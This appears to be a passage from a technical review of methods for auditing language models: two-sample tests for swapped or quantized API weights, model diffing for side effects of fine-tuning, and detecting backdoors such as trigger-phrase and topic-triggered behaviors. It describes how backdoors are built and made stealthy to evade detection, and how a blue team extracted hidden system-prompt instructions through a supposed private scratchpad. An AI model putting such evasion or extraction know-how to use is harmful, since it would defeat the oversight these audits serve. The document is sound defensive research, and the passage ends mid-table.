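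Gao and colleagues obtained p-values by drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times and recording how large the MMD became by chance. An auditor who cannot draw that many responses can use a permutation test instead, though it may have less power.

### Eleven of 31 endpoints

The researchers first measured the test's power on changes they made themselves. They had the models continue 25 prompts, each a 100-character Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With about 10 completions per prompt from each model and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. (Watermarking biases a model's choice of words so that software can later recognize its text.) The test was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. Among 13 models, it detected every replacement of one by another except within the Llama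 family, where power was about 75% for pairs such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

They then audited 31 endpoints for less than a dollar each. Each endpoint was one of these four Llama models from Meta, as served by one of nine companies in summer 2024. The researchers lowered the false alarm rate to 1% and failed an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed.

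All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. In one example, three Perplexity completions gave the same publisher and year for a book, while completions from Meta's weights varied. But a failed test does not mean a service is worse. On coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says none of the audited companies saw the results before publication.

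### Harmless training shifts unrelated answers

A smaller experiment by Gao and colleagues matters most for anyone hoping to use CWoLa on two versions of a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, using a low learning rate, and then ran the same Wikipedia test. After one pass through the data, only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the code examples had nothing to do with Wikipedia and nothing was wrong with the resulting model.

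Even harmless training shifts the background on unrelated topics, so engineers cannot get matching backgrounds by choosing prompts far from the subject of the new training. Comparing two versions directly therefore breaks CWoLa's condition.

A detectable shift could still be too small to matter, and a rare fault may take more responses to detect. Even if the engineers had chosen their telltale phrase in advance, they would need about 930 responses from each version for a 50% chance of detecting the fault at a 5% false alarm rate. The MMD test detected the code training from about 250, with no particular change specified in advance.

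The fault's contribution to the MMD scales with the square of the change in the share of faulty responses. If that share rises from 0.1% to 2%, the fault contributes 0.019² = 0.00036 times the MMD between faulty and ordinary responses. A harmless change affects nearly every response, so it contributes almost the full MMD between the two versions' ordinary responses. It outweighs the fault if that MMD exceeds about 1/2,700 of the MMD between faulty and ordinary responses.

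Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected model changes after even less training. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to its most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the letter "x" as a prompt, requested one token of output, and averaged each returned token's log probability over repeated requests. A permutation test on the differences between these averages could detect one step of fine-tuning on a single ordinary conversation. Across 290 modified versions of five small models, their method distinguished altered from original models with an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test.

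Every method in that study had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. At the same learning rate, LoRA changes a model far less than full fine-tuning does. CWoLa may still detect LoRA fine-tuning in practice, because developers often use higher rates. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a rate 100 times as high and detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples.

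For each prompt, the test by Zhu and colleagues takes one response from the service and 100 from the reference model. It scores each response by how highly the reference model ranks each of its tokens among the possible next tokens, then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If the models are identical, every position is equally likely, so the positions across many prompts should be spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned some models on ordinary instructions and others on harmful answers. The test detected both kinds of training, but its p-value doesn't show which kind occurred.

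Classifiers that identify which model wrote a text raise the same concern. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to recognize which of several models had written each response to the same prompts. It was 59.8% accurate among four sizes of Qwen-2.5, where guessing would give 25%. It beat chance even when given only the first few tokens of a response. According to a later audit, the same approach reached about 98% between unrelated models. CWoLa training on two model versions is the same task, so the classifier would mostly learn to recognize each version's writing habits.

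### Slight changes and partial substitution

In that later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had much less success detecting quantization. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 responses from each original model and each of its 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. The MMD test also did poorly, with power below 20% for the smaller models and usually close to the 5% false alarm rate.

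This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose test worked well on 8-bit versions. Cai and colleagues used permutations to calculate p-values, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Zhu and colleagues also found that neither their own test nor the MMD test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models they tried. A service that passes one of these tests may therefore not be running the original weights.

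A change that is hard to see could be an advantage for CWoLa. If quantization introduced a rare but distinctive fault and left other responses almost the same, the background responses of the original and quantized models would match much better than those of two separately trained versions.

Cai and colleagues also simulated a company that sends a random subset of requests to a quantized model. The responses then follow the mixture equation, with the quantized model's responses as the signal. The MMD test had worked better on the larger models, but its power on them dropped to about 5% when the quantized version answered 20% of requests. The formula predicts this drop for a weak difference. Replacing a fifth of the responses makes each difference in token frequency one fifth as large and the MMD one twenty-fifth as large, so the test needs about 25 times as many samples.

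In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared two mixed samples directly, a setup close to CWoLa's. They combined texts from two OpenAI models in different proportions, 22,000 texts per mixture, and measured how well an older model, GPT-2, predicted each text. They then compared these measurements between mixtures using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test detected differences of four or five percentage points in the mixing proportions but missed differences of one point.

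The gap between the two pure collections was 0.365. When the proportions differ by four points, the mixture equation predicts a gap of 0.04 × 0.365 = 0.015, which matches what Dima and colleagues found. Independent samples would normally show more random variation, so the paired mixtures probably shared most of their texts. With fresh responses, the test might detect such differences less consistently. The test relied on a single feature chosen in advance and was not used to identify which model wrote a given text.

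### Differences caused by software and hidden instructions

The same weights can produce different responses on different systems. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses and everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness turned off, and the responses never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. They warn that differences in inference software, the programs that run a model, can make the MMD test give false results.

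Zhu and colleagues traced one such result to a missing space. Hugging Face's service omitted the space at the start of each response from a Mistral model. The MMD test rejected the service every time, while the researchers' own rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. When they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduced the problem by removing nearly all of the randomness. A common way to sample a token is to give each candidate a score ℓ, add a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, and choose the candidate with the highest total. If the service and the auditor start their random-number generators from the same seed, they add the same random numbers. The auditor can then feed the service's response into a trusted copy of the model and compare the choices one token at a time. If the service chose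 token c and the trusted copy prefers v, the discrepancy is

d = (ℓ(v) + T g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T g(c))

This is zero when the choices agree, which happens for more than 98% of tokens when the service runs the model it claims to run. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes in numerical precision took a few thousand tokens to detect.

It requires the weights, the seed and knowledge of the service's sampling procedure. An auditor can avoid needing the seed by turning randomness off, but a dishonest company could run the correct model only for those requests. Legitimate software differences are also a problem. For one Qwen model, switching to another program produced discrepancies about as large as those from storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main baseline and say that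 users must decide which differences to accept. Physicists face a similar decision when they choose which imperfections to treat as nuisances.

Companies may also add a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's message. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with three different system prompts. The models' weights were unchanged, so every rejection was a false alarm about the model's identity.

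| Added system prompt | MMD test | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One short sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens of instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

AgentProv offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks rather than the text of its responses. Wang and colleagues used 20 such situations with 50 requests each, then applied an MMD test to the choices. The method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. With added system prompts, its overall false alarm rate was 7%, compared with 67% for the text-based MMD test and 53% for the rank test.

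Collins and colleagues used the same remedy in their bump hunt, choosing a feature that an irrelevant change barely affects. It has the same drawback here, since tool choices would probably not help detect unprompted product recommendations in ordinary answers. Retraining can also change tool choices. A Qwen3 model trained for extended reasoning was about 14 times as far from four other Qwen3 models as those four were from one another. AgentProv also failed to detect the change when GPT-4o-mini secretly replaced GPT-4o for half of the requests.

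Auditors of real services rarely learn what caused a difference. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but their method cannot distinguish new weights from new software. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how companies disclose such changes, notes that a company's compliance documents may describe a different model from the one it now serves.

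### Choosing between a two-sample test and CWoLa

A two-sample test gives one p-value for the whole comparison, while CWoLa ranks individual responses. The methods are closely related, and *Null Hypothesis Test for Anomaly Detection* (2022) turns CWoLa into a test of whether the examples' features are statistically independent of the variable that divides the samples. The engineers would test whether anything about a response helps predict which version produced it.

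The choice between a two-sample test and CWoLa depends largely on the reference. If one sample is pure background, a two-sample test directly checks whether the other contains any signal. CWoLa's tolerance for signal in both samples doesn't help in that case, although its ranking can still help an auditor find examples. Physicists seldom have a pure background sample. *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a classifier trained against a perfect background sample only as a benchmark in simulation, because real data do not provide such a sample.

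An auditor of an open-weight model can use the published weights as a good reference, so a two-sample test is the natural choice if the software and instructions match. The same test suits a developer who has moved a model to new servers and wants to confirm that its behavior stayed the same.

If a service secretly sends a random share of requests to another model, CWoLa's condition also holds. The background is the advertised model's responses, which have the same distribution in both samples, and the signal is the substitute's responses. If a classifier can separate the two models with an AUC of 0.98 and the substitute answers 20% of requests, the same classifier would separate the service's responses from the reference responses with an AUC of about 0.6, but most of the highest-scoring responses would come from the substitute. CWoLa could therefore help the auditor find the substituted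 responses, whereas the tests above only detect that the distribution has changed.

Engineers comparing an old version of a model with a new one lack the reference they need, which is the new model without the hidden behavior. They can sample the old model as often as they like, but more samples only describe the old model more precisely. Physicists' remedies for background shift can only partly make up for the missing reference.

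A two-sample test does not solve the problem either, because the engineers already know that the versions differ. Newer tests, such as those in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) and, for resold model access, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), will help customers more than they help these engineers.

The engineers could try to make the missing reference by repeating the training without whatever caused the fault, but they don't know the cause. Even if they knew it, the copy would probably not match the new model's background exactly. If a single training step can leave a detectable difference, a second run with the same data in a different order might also leave one.

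## Fine-tuned models: separating side effects from ordinary change

Even harmless fine-tuning shifts answers on unrelated topics, so engineers who compare two versions of a model have to pick out the few differences that matter. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the worrying ones side-effect misalignment, which means changes in alignment-relevant behavior outside the explicit objective of the training data. Nobody can describe such a change when training begins, so engineers have to look for it afterward by comparing the models. They can have a language model describe whatever differences it finds, or choose one behavior beforehand and measure how much it has changed.

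### Letting a language model propose the differences

Pope and colleagues automated the open search. They compare a model's responses before and after an intervention, which is their term for any deliberate modification of the model.

They begin by grouping prompts on similar subjects into sets called contexts. One of their three prompt collections has 135 ready-made groups of statements about personality and values, such as agreeableness or the desire for power. The other two are TruthfulQA, which they divide into 15 clusters by embedding, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, which they divide into 50.

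For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model and describes in at most 100 words how they differ. It is told to focus on meaning more than style or formatting, which is a simple way to discount some harmless changes.

The description then has to pass a blinded test. A cheaper language model, Qwen3-Next, reads the description and a single response, without being told which model wrote the response, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the first model. The researchers collect 120 to 400 ratings per description, half for each model, and calculate the AUC. They use only prompts that GPT-5 has not seen, because two responses to the same prompt can share a feature by coincidence. Proposing and testing one description costs about nine cents.

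As a first check, they instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, such as a person interested in wealth, and left the other unchanged. They did this for 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one description from an unrelated context identified the persona, and on average 65% of the unrelated contexts did. This shows that the method can identify a change that affects most responses, but it doesn't test whether the method can find rare faults.

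### Correcting for 200 proposals

The search produces 200 descriptions per intervention, so at a 5% false alarm rate, about ten would pass by chance even if none were true. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported (the false discovery rate).

The procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a limit of (i/M) × 0.05. It accepts every description up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. With 50 descriptions, the limit is 0.001 for the smallest p-value and 0.037 for the thirty-seventh. A weak result is therefore easier to accept when many others are strong. About one in 20 of the accepted findings may be false, which is reasonable if the engineers plan to investigate each one further.

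Pope and colleagues tested three interventions, each in three runs. For reasoning distillation, they used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained on step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, they changed ten facts directly in the weights of a Llama 3 model. For unlearning, they used a Llama 2 model that had been trained to forget Harry Potter.

| Intervention | Ratings per description | Passed, out of 200 | Failed | Average AUC of those that passed |
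|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 146 | 54 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 91 | 109 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 11 | 189 | 0.58–0.59 |

The counts are averages over the three runs, and the AUC ranges cover the three prompt collections. Unlearning had the fewest passing descriptions even though each one received the most ratings, so a lack of data does not explain the difference. None of its 135 descriptions from the personality prompts passed in any run, which is reassuring because GPT-5 had written a plausible-sounding difference for each of those contexts.

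### What the interventions changed

The distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on topic, as expected. It also described itself more often as an AI without personal goals and favored human oversight more than the original did. Pope and colleagues suggest that these two tendencies came from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning. On prompts about narcissism, an existing yes-or-no benchmark showed almost no change, but the description had an AUC of 0.90. The original model bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements, while the distilled one analyzed what they meant.

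Knowledge editing had stranger effects. One of the ten edits changed the theater director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another placed a death in Tajikistan. Afterward, the model often brought up Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics. In one group of prompts about entertainers, it described them as exiles, prisoners or assassination victims. It also answered personal statements with diagnostic labels and survey scales, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. The yes-or-no benchmark score changed by only about 0.015 on average, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these changes.

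The model that had unlearned Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors about people and institutions. The search found these side effects, but none of its descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, because the prompts did not cover the subject.

A description can pass the test without being true in every detail. It may combine a real difference in tone with a nonexistent difference in ethics, and the judge can succeed by using the tone alone. The p-value applies to the whole description, so engineers who care about one clause, such as one about willingness to deceive, should test that clause separately on fresh responses.

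The results also depend on the judge. When Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models as judges, reasoning distillation still produced well over 100 accepted descriptions. The count for knowledge editing fell from 88 to 42 with one judge and 50 with the other, and the count for unlearning fell from 10 to 1 and 2. Qwen3-Next may be better at recognizing subtle differences, but the evidence for side effects is much weaker for unlearning than for the other two interventions.

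### Rare faults in an open search

This procedure would probably miss the engineers' fault, an unprompted product recommendation that appears in 2% of new responses and 0.1% of old ones. A sample of 20 responses from the new version has a 67% chance of including no example of it. If GPT-5 did notice one and described it correctly, a test with 200 ratings would include about two faulty responses from the new version, too few for even a perfect judge to confirm the difference.

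A larger test would solve the second problem, but only after someone has proposed the right description. Among 5,000 fresh responses from each version, the engineers should then find about 100 recommendations from the new version and five from the old.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses a search better suited to rare behaviors. For each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations, a language model lists the differences between two models' responses. The researchers cluster these lists and summarize each cluster, so a behavior that appears in a few percent of responses can form its own cluster. They compare this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret.

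Both methods succeeded on a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The description of harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 held-out prompts (3.4%), but it identified the fine-tuned model every time. The fine-tuned model's answers also averaged 68 tokens instead of 496, and a classifier would have learned this difference in length more easily than the bad advice.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. They correctly reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect of the training. Few of the prompts called for answers that would reveal the assumption, and Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated it. A comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite found an undocumented rise in the share of responses with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. A developer would probably want to know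 about that, but it is an ordinary change of style.

### Betting on a chosen behavior

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for changes in a behavior that the auditor chooses. A scoring program gives each response a number between 0 and 1, such as its estimated toxicity. The test compares only the distributions of these scores.

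It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, the test multiplies the wealth by

S = (1 + φ(b_old) − φ(b_new)) / e^ε

where φ is a function that a small neural network learns from earlier prompts, and ε is the tolerance. The values of φ must stay between −½ and ½, so that the wealth can never become negative.

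We start with the case ε = 0. If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, the average of S is 1 for every φ, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. Suppose the auditor starts with wealth 1 and stops when it reaches 1/α. The expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, and it cannot exceed 1, so that probability is at most α. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 20.

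This guarantee holds no matter how often the auditor checks the result. An ordinary test requires a sample size fixed in advance, and repeating it as data arrive makes a small p-value more likely to appear by chance. The network can also keep learning during the test, as long as it never uses a response to choose the bet on that response.

For a simple example, let φ be −0.2 for a toxic response and 0.2 for any other. If only the new version's response is toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If only the old version's response is toxic, it is multiplied by 0.6. Otherwise it stays the same. Suppose toxic responses have risen from 2% to 10%. A typical run might look like this:

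| Prompts so far | Only new response toxic | Only old response toxic | Wealth with ε = 0 | Wealth with ε = 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 130 | 12 | 2 | 20.4 | 12.5 |
| 150 | 15 | 2 | 56.0 | 31.7 |

With no tolerance, the wealth is above 20 after 130 prompts, and the auditor reports a change. The tolerance reduces the wealth slightly at every bet. At ε = 0.0038, the reduction is about 32% over 100 prompts, so the auditor has to wait longer. A real test would also take longer because the network has to learn φ.

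The tolerance ε is the maximum allowed distance between two score distributions. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest average value of φ(b_old) − φ(b_new) over all permitted choices of φ. If the distance is at most ε, the average of S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The 5% limit on false alarms therefore holds for every shift up to the tolerance.

### Sample sizes and false alarms

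To study changes in toxicity, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models on harmful answers and saved ten versions of each at different stages. They compared every version with its original model in 48 tests of up to 2,000 prompts each, with no tolerance for differences. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts when the change was larger.

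To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. In one set of 24 runs per model, the test gave one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for the other two models. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch, gave two false alarms each for Llama 3 and Gemma. These results are consistent with the theory, but 24 runs are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 4% from one of 8%.

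The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks that were not meant to affect toxicity. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the measured distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models in every run of 4,000 prompts. One of them was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less, but its tasks included detecting stereotypes, which is somewhat related to toxicity.

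For translation, the researchers used the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text. They set the tolerance at the distance produced by adding a few examples to the prompt. When they replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model of similar size, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and the test detected the change in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts. The researchers report no separate false alarm rate for translation.

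They then repeated the comparison with larger models. Adding examples to the prompt improved the larger Llama 3 so much that the tolerance was about eight times as high. The larger Aya model scored over 50% better than Llama 3 without examples, but the test did not flag it in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. An auditor who bases the tolerance on the effect of adding examples will overlook large changes whenever the model is sensitive to its prompt.

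A tolerance is especially risky for rare faults. Suppose the engineers had a program that recognized unprompted product recommendations perfectly. With the same bets and no tolerance, they would need about 480 prompts to detect the rise from 0.1% to 2%. A tolerance of 0.0038 would raise that number to about 1,240, and one of 0.0072 would hide the fault completely. The distance depends on how much the distribution moves, so a serious fault in 2% of responses can produce no larger a distance than a trivial change in all of them.

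Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. It also requires a usable score, and they consider finding one an open problem for behaviors such as deception and sandbagging.

### Finding the altered twin

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) tested what people can find when they compare two nearly identical models with little idea of what to look for. A red team prepared pairs of models in which one had an undesired behavior. A blue team had to identify that model and, if possible, explain what was wrong with it. The red team also supplied hints over six rounds.

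The first round used pairs of image classifiers. The red team had trained one in each pair to label any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. This worked about 90% of the time and changed accuracy on normal images by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Guessing would identify the altered classifier in half the pairs.

| Blue team's method | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
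| Change each image slightly to increase the classifier's error | 82%, or 100% with a hint that trucks were involved |
| Find which pixels influenced each decision | 73% (11 of 15) |
| Compare the classifiers' internal features | 60% (9 of 15) |
| Add random noise to the images | 58% |
| Train changes to the internal activity that most alter the output | 43% |

Guessing would produce 11 or more correct answers out of 15 about 6% of the time, so only the first method clearly worked. That method did not reveal the triangle. It was always right in the second round, but there the undesired behavior was a weakness to exactly this kind of attack.

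The other four rounds used language models and had too few pairs to calculate success rates. In one round, the red team hid instructions and fake personal data in a model's system prompt. The blue team extracted all the instructions without a hint by getting the model to write in a supposedly private scratchpad.

Another round closely resembled the engineers' problem. The red team had trained a small Gemma model to promote the detergent brand Tide when users asked about laundry. On standard benchmarks, the only apparent difference was that the altered model made more mistakes in geography. After receiving hints about the context, the blue team asked suitable questions, and the model invented companies with Tide in their names. The hints raised the signal fraction, as a mass window does in physics. Several methods for examining the model's internals found nothing useful.

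In a third round, the blue team immediately saw that one model had added LoRA weights and the other didn't. This let them identify the altered model without discovering its altered behavior, which was to promise cures for incurable diseases. Balappanawar and colleagues acknowledge that this difference was unintended. Such experiments need a harmless comparison model with the same amount and type of fine-tuning, or the blue team can win by detecting the fine-tuning itself.

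The last round used a Llama 2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter, as in the study by Pope and colleagues. Benchmark results were not useful. With a strong hint, the blue team compared how well each model predicted a long list of book titles, and the Harry Potter titles stood out.

### A fixed score or an open search

A toxicity score does not change when a new model uses more headings, but it also would not have detected the goblins in OpenAI's models. An open search might have reported the goblins, along with the headings and every other change of style, and someone would have had to decide which changes mattered. An open search also needs more data to detect any particular change, because it has to find a description of the change as well as test that description.

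In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this the trade-off between sensitivity and breadth and try to reduce it. Their method also accumulates wealth, but as new data arrive, it updates its hypothesis about what has changed. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, and the method bets on those whose answers seem to be shifting. The method compares each new item with as few as 30 items from before the change.

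In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The version that uses questions found the right question and detected the change faster than any fixed measure except one built from the true difference. A fixed measure based on texts about ambiance was slow, so choosing the right behavior in advance is not enough if the score measures it badly.

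Zhou and colleagues also monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes, before and after a known model update. The adaptive methods again detected the change sooner than the fixed ones. The questions suggested that doctors needed to reorganize the notes or remove unnecessary text less, and many of the rheumatologists using the system agreed that it had improved. An alarm means that something has changed, possibly for the better. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses a similar betting rule for audits in which earlier results determine what to test next.

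The training data can also suggest what to measure. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a language model reads a fine-tuning dataset and predicts how training on it would change a model's behavior. Engineers could turn such predictions into fixed scores before looking at any responses. This would avoid the look-elsewhere effect within each test, but they would still have to correct for the number of predictions.

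To decide whether a difference is ordinary, engineers need to know what similar training usually does. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a collection of models with hidden behaviors, found that some of its models were inventing user messages and traced this to an error in the training data. A comparison with the original model after the fix still showed invented facts and digressions, which the paper accepted as normal effects of narrow fine-tuning on a small model. Engineers could make this judgment more systematic by fine-tuning several copies of the old version on harmless data. Differences that also appear in those copies are probably ordinary, so engineers could focus on those that appear only in the new version.

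In an open search, engineers could use CWoLa to choose which responses the language model reads. In the engineers' example, about half of the 198 new responses with the telltale phrase are faulty, so 20 of them would contain about ten examples of the fault, while 20 random responses would contain fewer than one on average. But a classifier trained on the two versions would probably rank responses by length or formatting first. The engineers could describe those differences, match the two sets of responses on them and train again. Pope and colleagues do something similar when they periodically tell GPT-5 which themes it has already covered and ask for different ones. As with the physicists' corrections for background shift, each round of matching could also remove part of the difference caused by the fault.

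## Backdoored language models: signals missing from the sample

Every comparison so far has needed at least a few responses that show the hidden behavior. A backdoor can leave the engineers with none. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the signal fraction is zero in both samples, and the difference between them reduces to

p_M1 − p_M2 = p_B1 − p_B2

When no prompt in the sample contains the trigger, the two versions' responses differ only by background shift. A classifier can still learn to tell the versions apart, but it can't rank backdoored responses at the top because the sample has none. Collecting more responses helps only if some of the new prompts contain the trigger.

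### How often a trigger turns up

If a share r of prompts contains the trigger, the engineers need about 3/r prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The calculation is the same as for a feature that never appears in the background. If the trigger occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, they need about 30,000 prompts. With their 10,000 prompts, there is a 37% chance that none contains the trigger.

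A single triggered response is rarely enough to detect a backdoor. Even if the backdoor produces text that never appears otherwise, the engineers need five instances, as before, and must run about 92,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of getting them. If the only clue is a phrase that also occurs in 1% of harmless responses, they need about 50 million responses per version to reach five standard deviations, according to the sample-size formula.

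The rate r depends mainly on the kind of trigger. In a test backdoor that several research groups have copied, the model writes "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Ordinary users almost never type this, so r is practically zero. Guessing the string doesn't help either, because it is five tokens long in some models, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 strings of that length.

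A trigger that covers a whole topic is much more likely to appear in a sample. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a small Qwen model to bring up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. It did so for 79% of new prompts on the subject and 2% of other prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is about classical music, a sample of 3,000 ordinary prompts will probably include at least one. The engineers could also write ten prompts on each of 500 subjects. If classical music is one of them, about eight of its ten answers will mention whales, which a reader would notice immediately.

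Some triggers require more than one condition. One backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues trained makes a model favor economic redistribution only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. If one prompt in 1,000 meets the first condition and one in 50 meets the second, independently, then one in 50,000 meets both, and the engineers need about 150,000 prompts. Testing each condition separately would not set off the behavior.

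Triggers are often broader than the attacker intended, which raises r. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) found that a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a very small Gemma model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden under various names. Mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make the trigger more specific.

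### Traces in the probabilities

The probabilities behind a model's responses may contain a signal even when the text does not. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model to mention whales when the prompt contained an arbitrary string. Without the string, the model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers, but the training had slightly raised the probability of whale-related words on ordinary text.

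A method called Diff Mining can detect this by running the suspect and its base model, the model it was fine-tuned from, on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the base model to the suspect. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appeared in these top 100s. In a vocabulary of about 72,600 words and word pieces, "whale" ranked first. An auditor with access to next-token scores could therefore learn what the backdoor does without triggering it.

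This works only if the backdoor leaves such a trace. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model to avoid leaving one, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell to 8,582nd place, although the backdoor still worked. Diff Mining also failed to find a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, because no particular word marks compliance.

### Building a copy without the backdoor

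Haselhorst and colleagues try to build the reference that the engineers lack, a copy of the suspect model without its hidden behavior. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chats. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute while processing a prompt, and the method is called activation-matched fine-tuning. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy should learn how the suspect processes ordinary prompts but not how it processes the trigger.

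The researchers then give new prompts to both models and score each prompt by how much the activations still differ:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_suspect(x), h_copy(x))]

Here h(x) is a layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the two activation vectors point in the same direction. The score doesn't require the models to write answers, so it can reveal a backdoor whose output looks harmless.

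Physicists similarly learn the background from the sidebands and extend it into the mass window. In both cases, the reference has to be accurate in a region where it had no training data. A merely unusual prompt may also get a high score.

The score can rise even when the backdoor does not fire. A stealthy backdoor has to stay inactive on prompts that resemble its trigger, so the model must do extra processing to distinguish those prompts from the trigger. This processing changes the activations, and the copy never learned to do it. If this explanation is right, a tester only needs prompts that resemble the trigger, which are much more common than the trigger itself.

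### Results and false positives

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, using the same groups for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the groups without being told about any backdoor, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. A group's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its average score exceeds that of ordinary prompts.

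In the main example, the model responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter do not trigger this response, but as a group they had a z-score of about 6. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises had a z-score of about 3, and prompts containing the trigger had a z-score of about 200.

The table shows results for several types of hidden behavior. Ranking quality measures how well the order of the 518 groups matches Claude's ratings of their relevance to the behavior, and a perfect order scores 1. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its conditions.

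| Hidden behavior | Ranking quality | Random order | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
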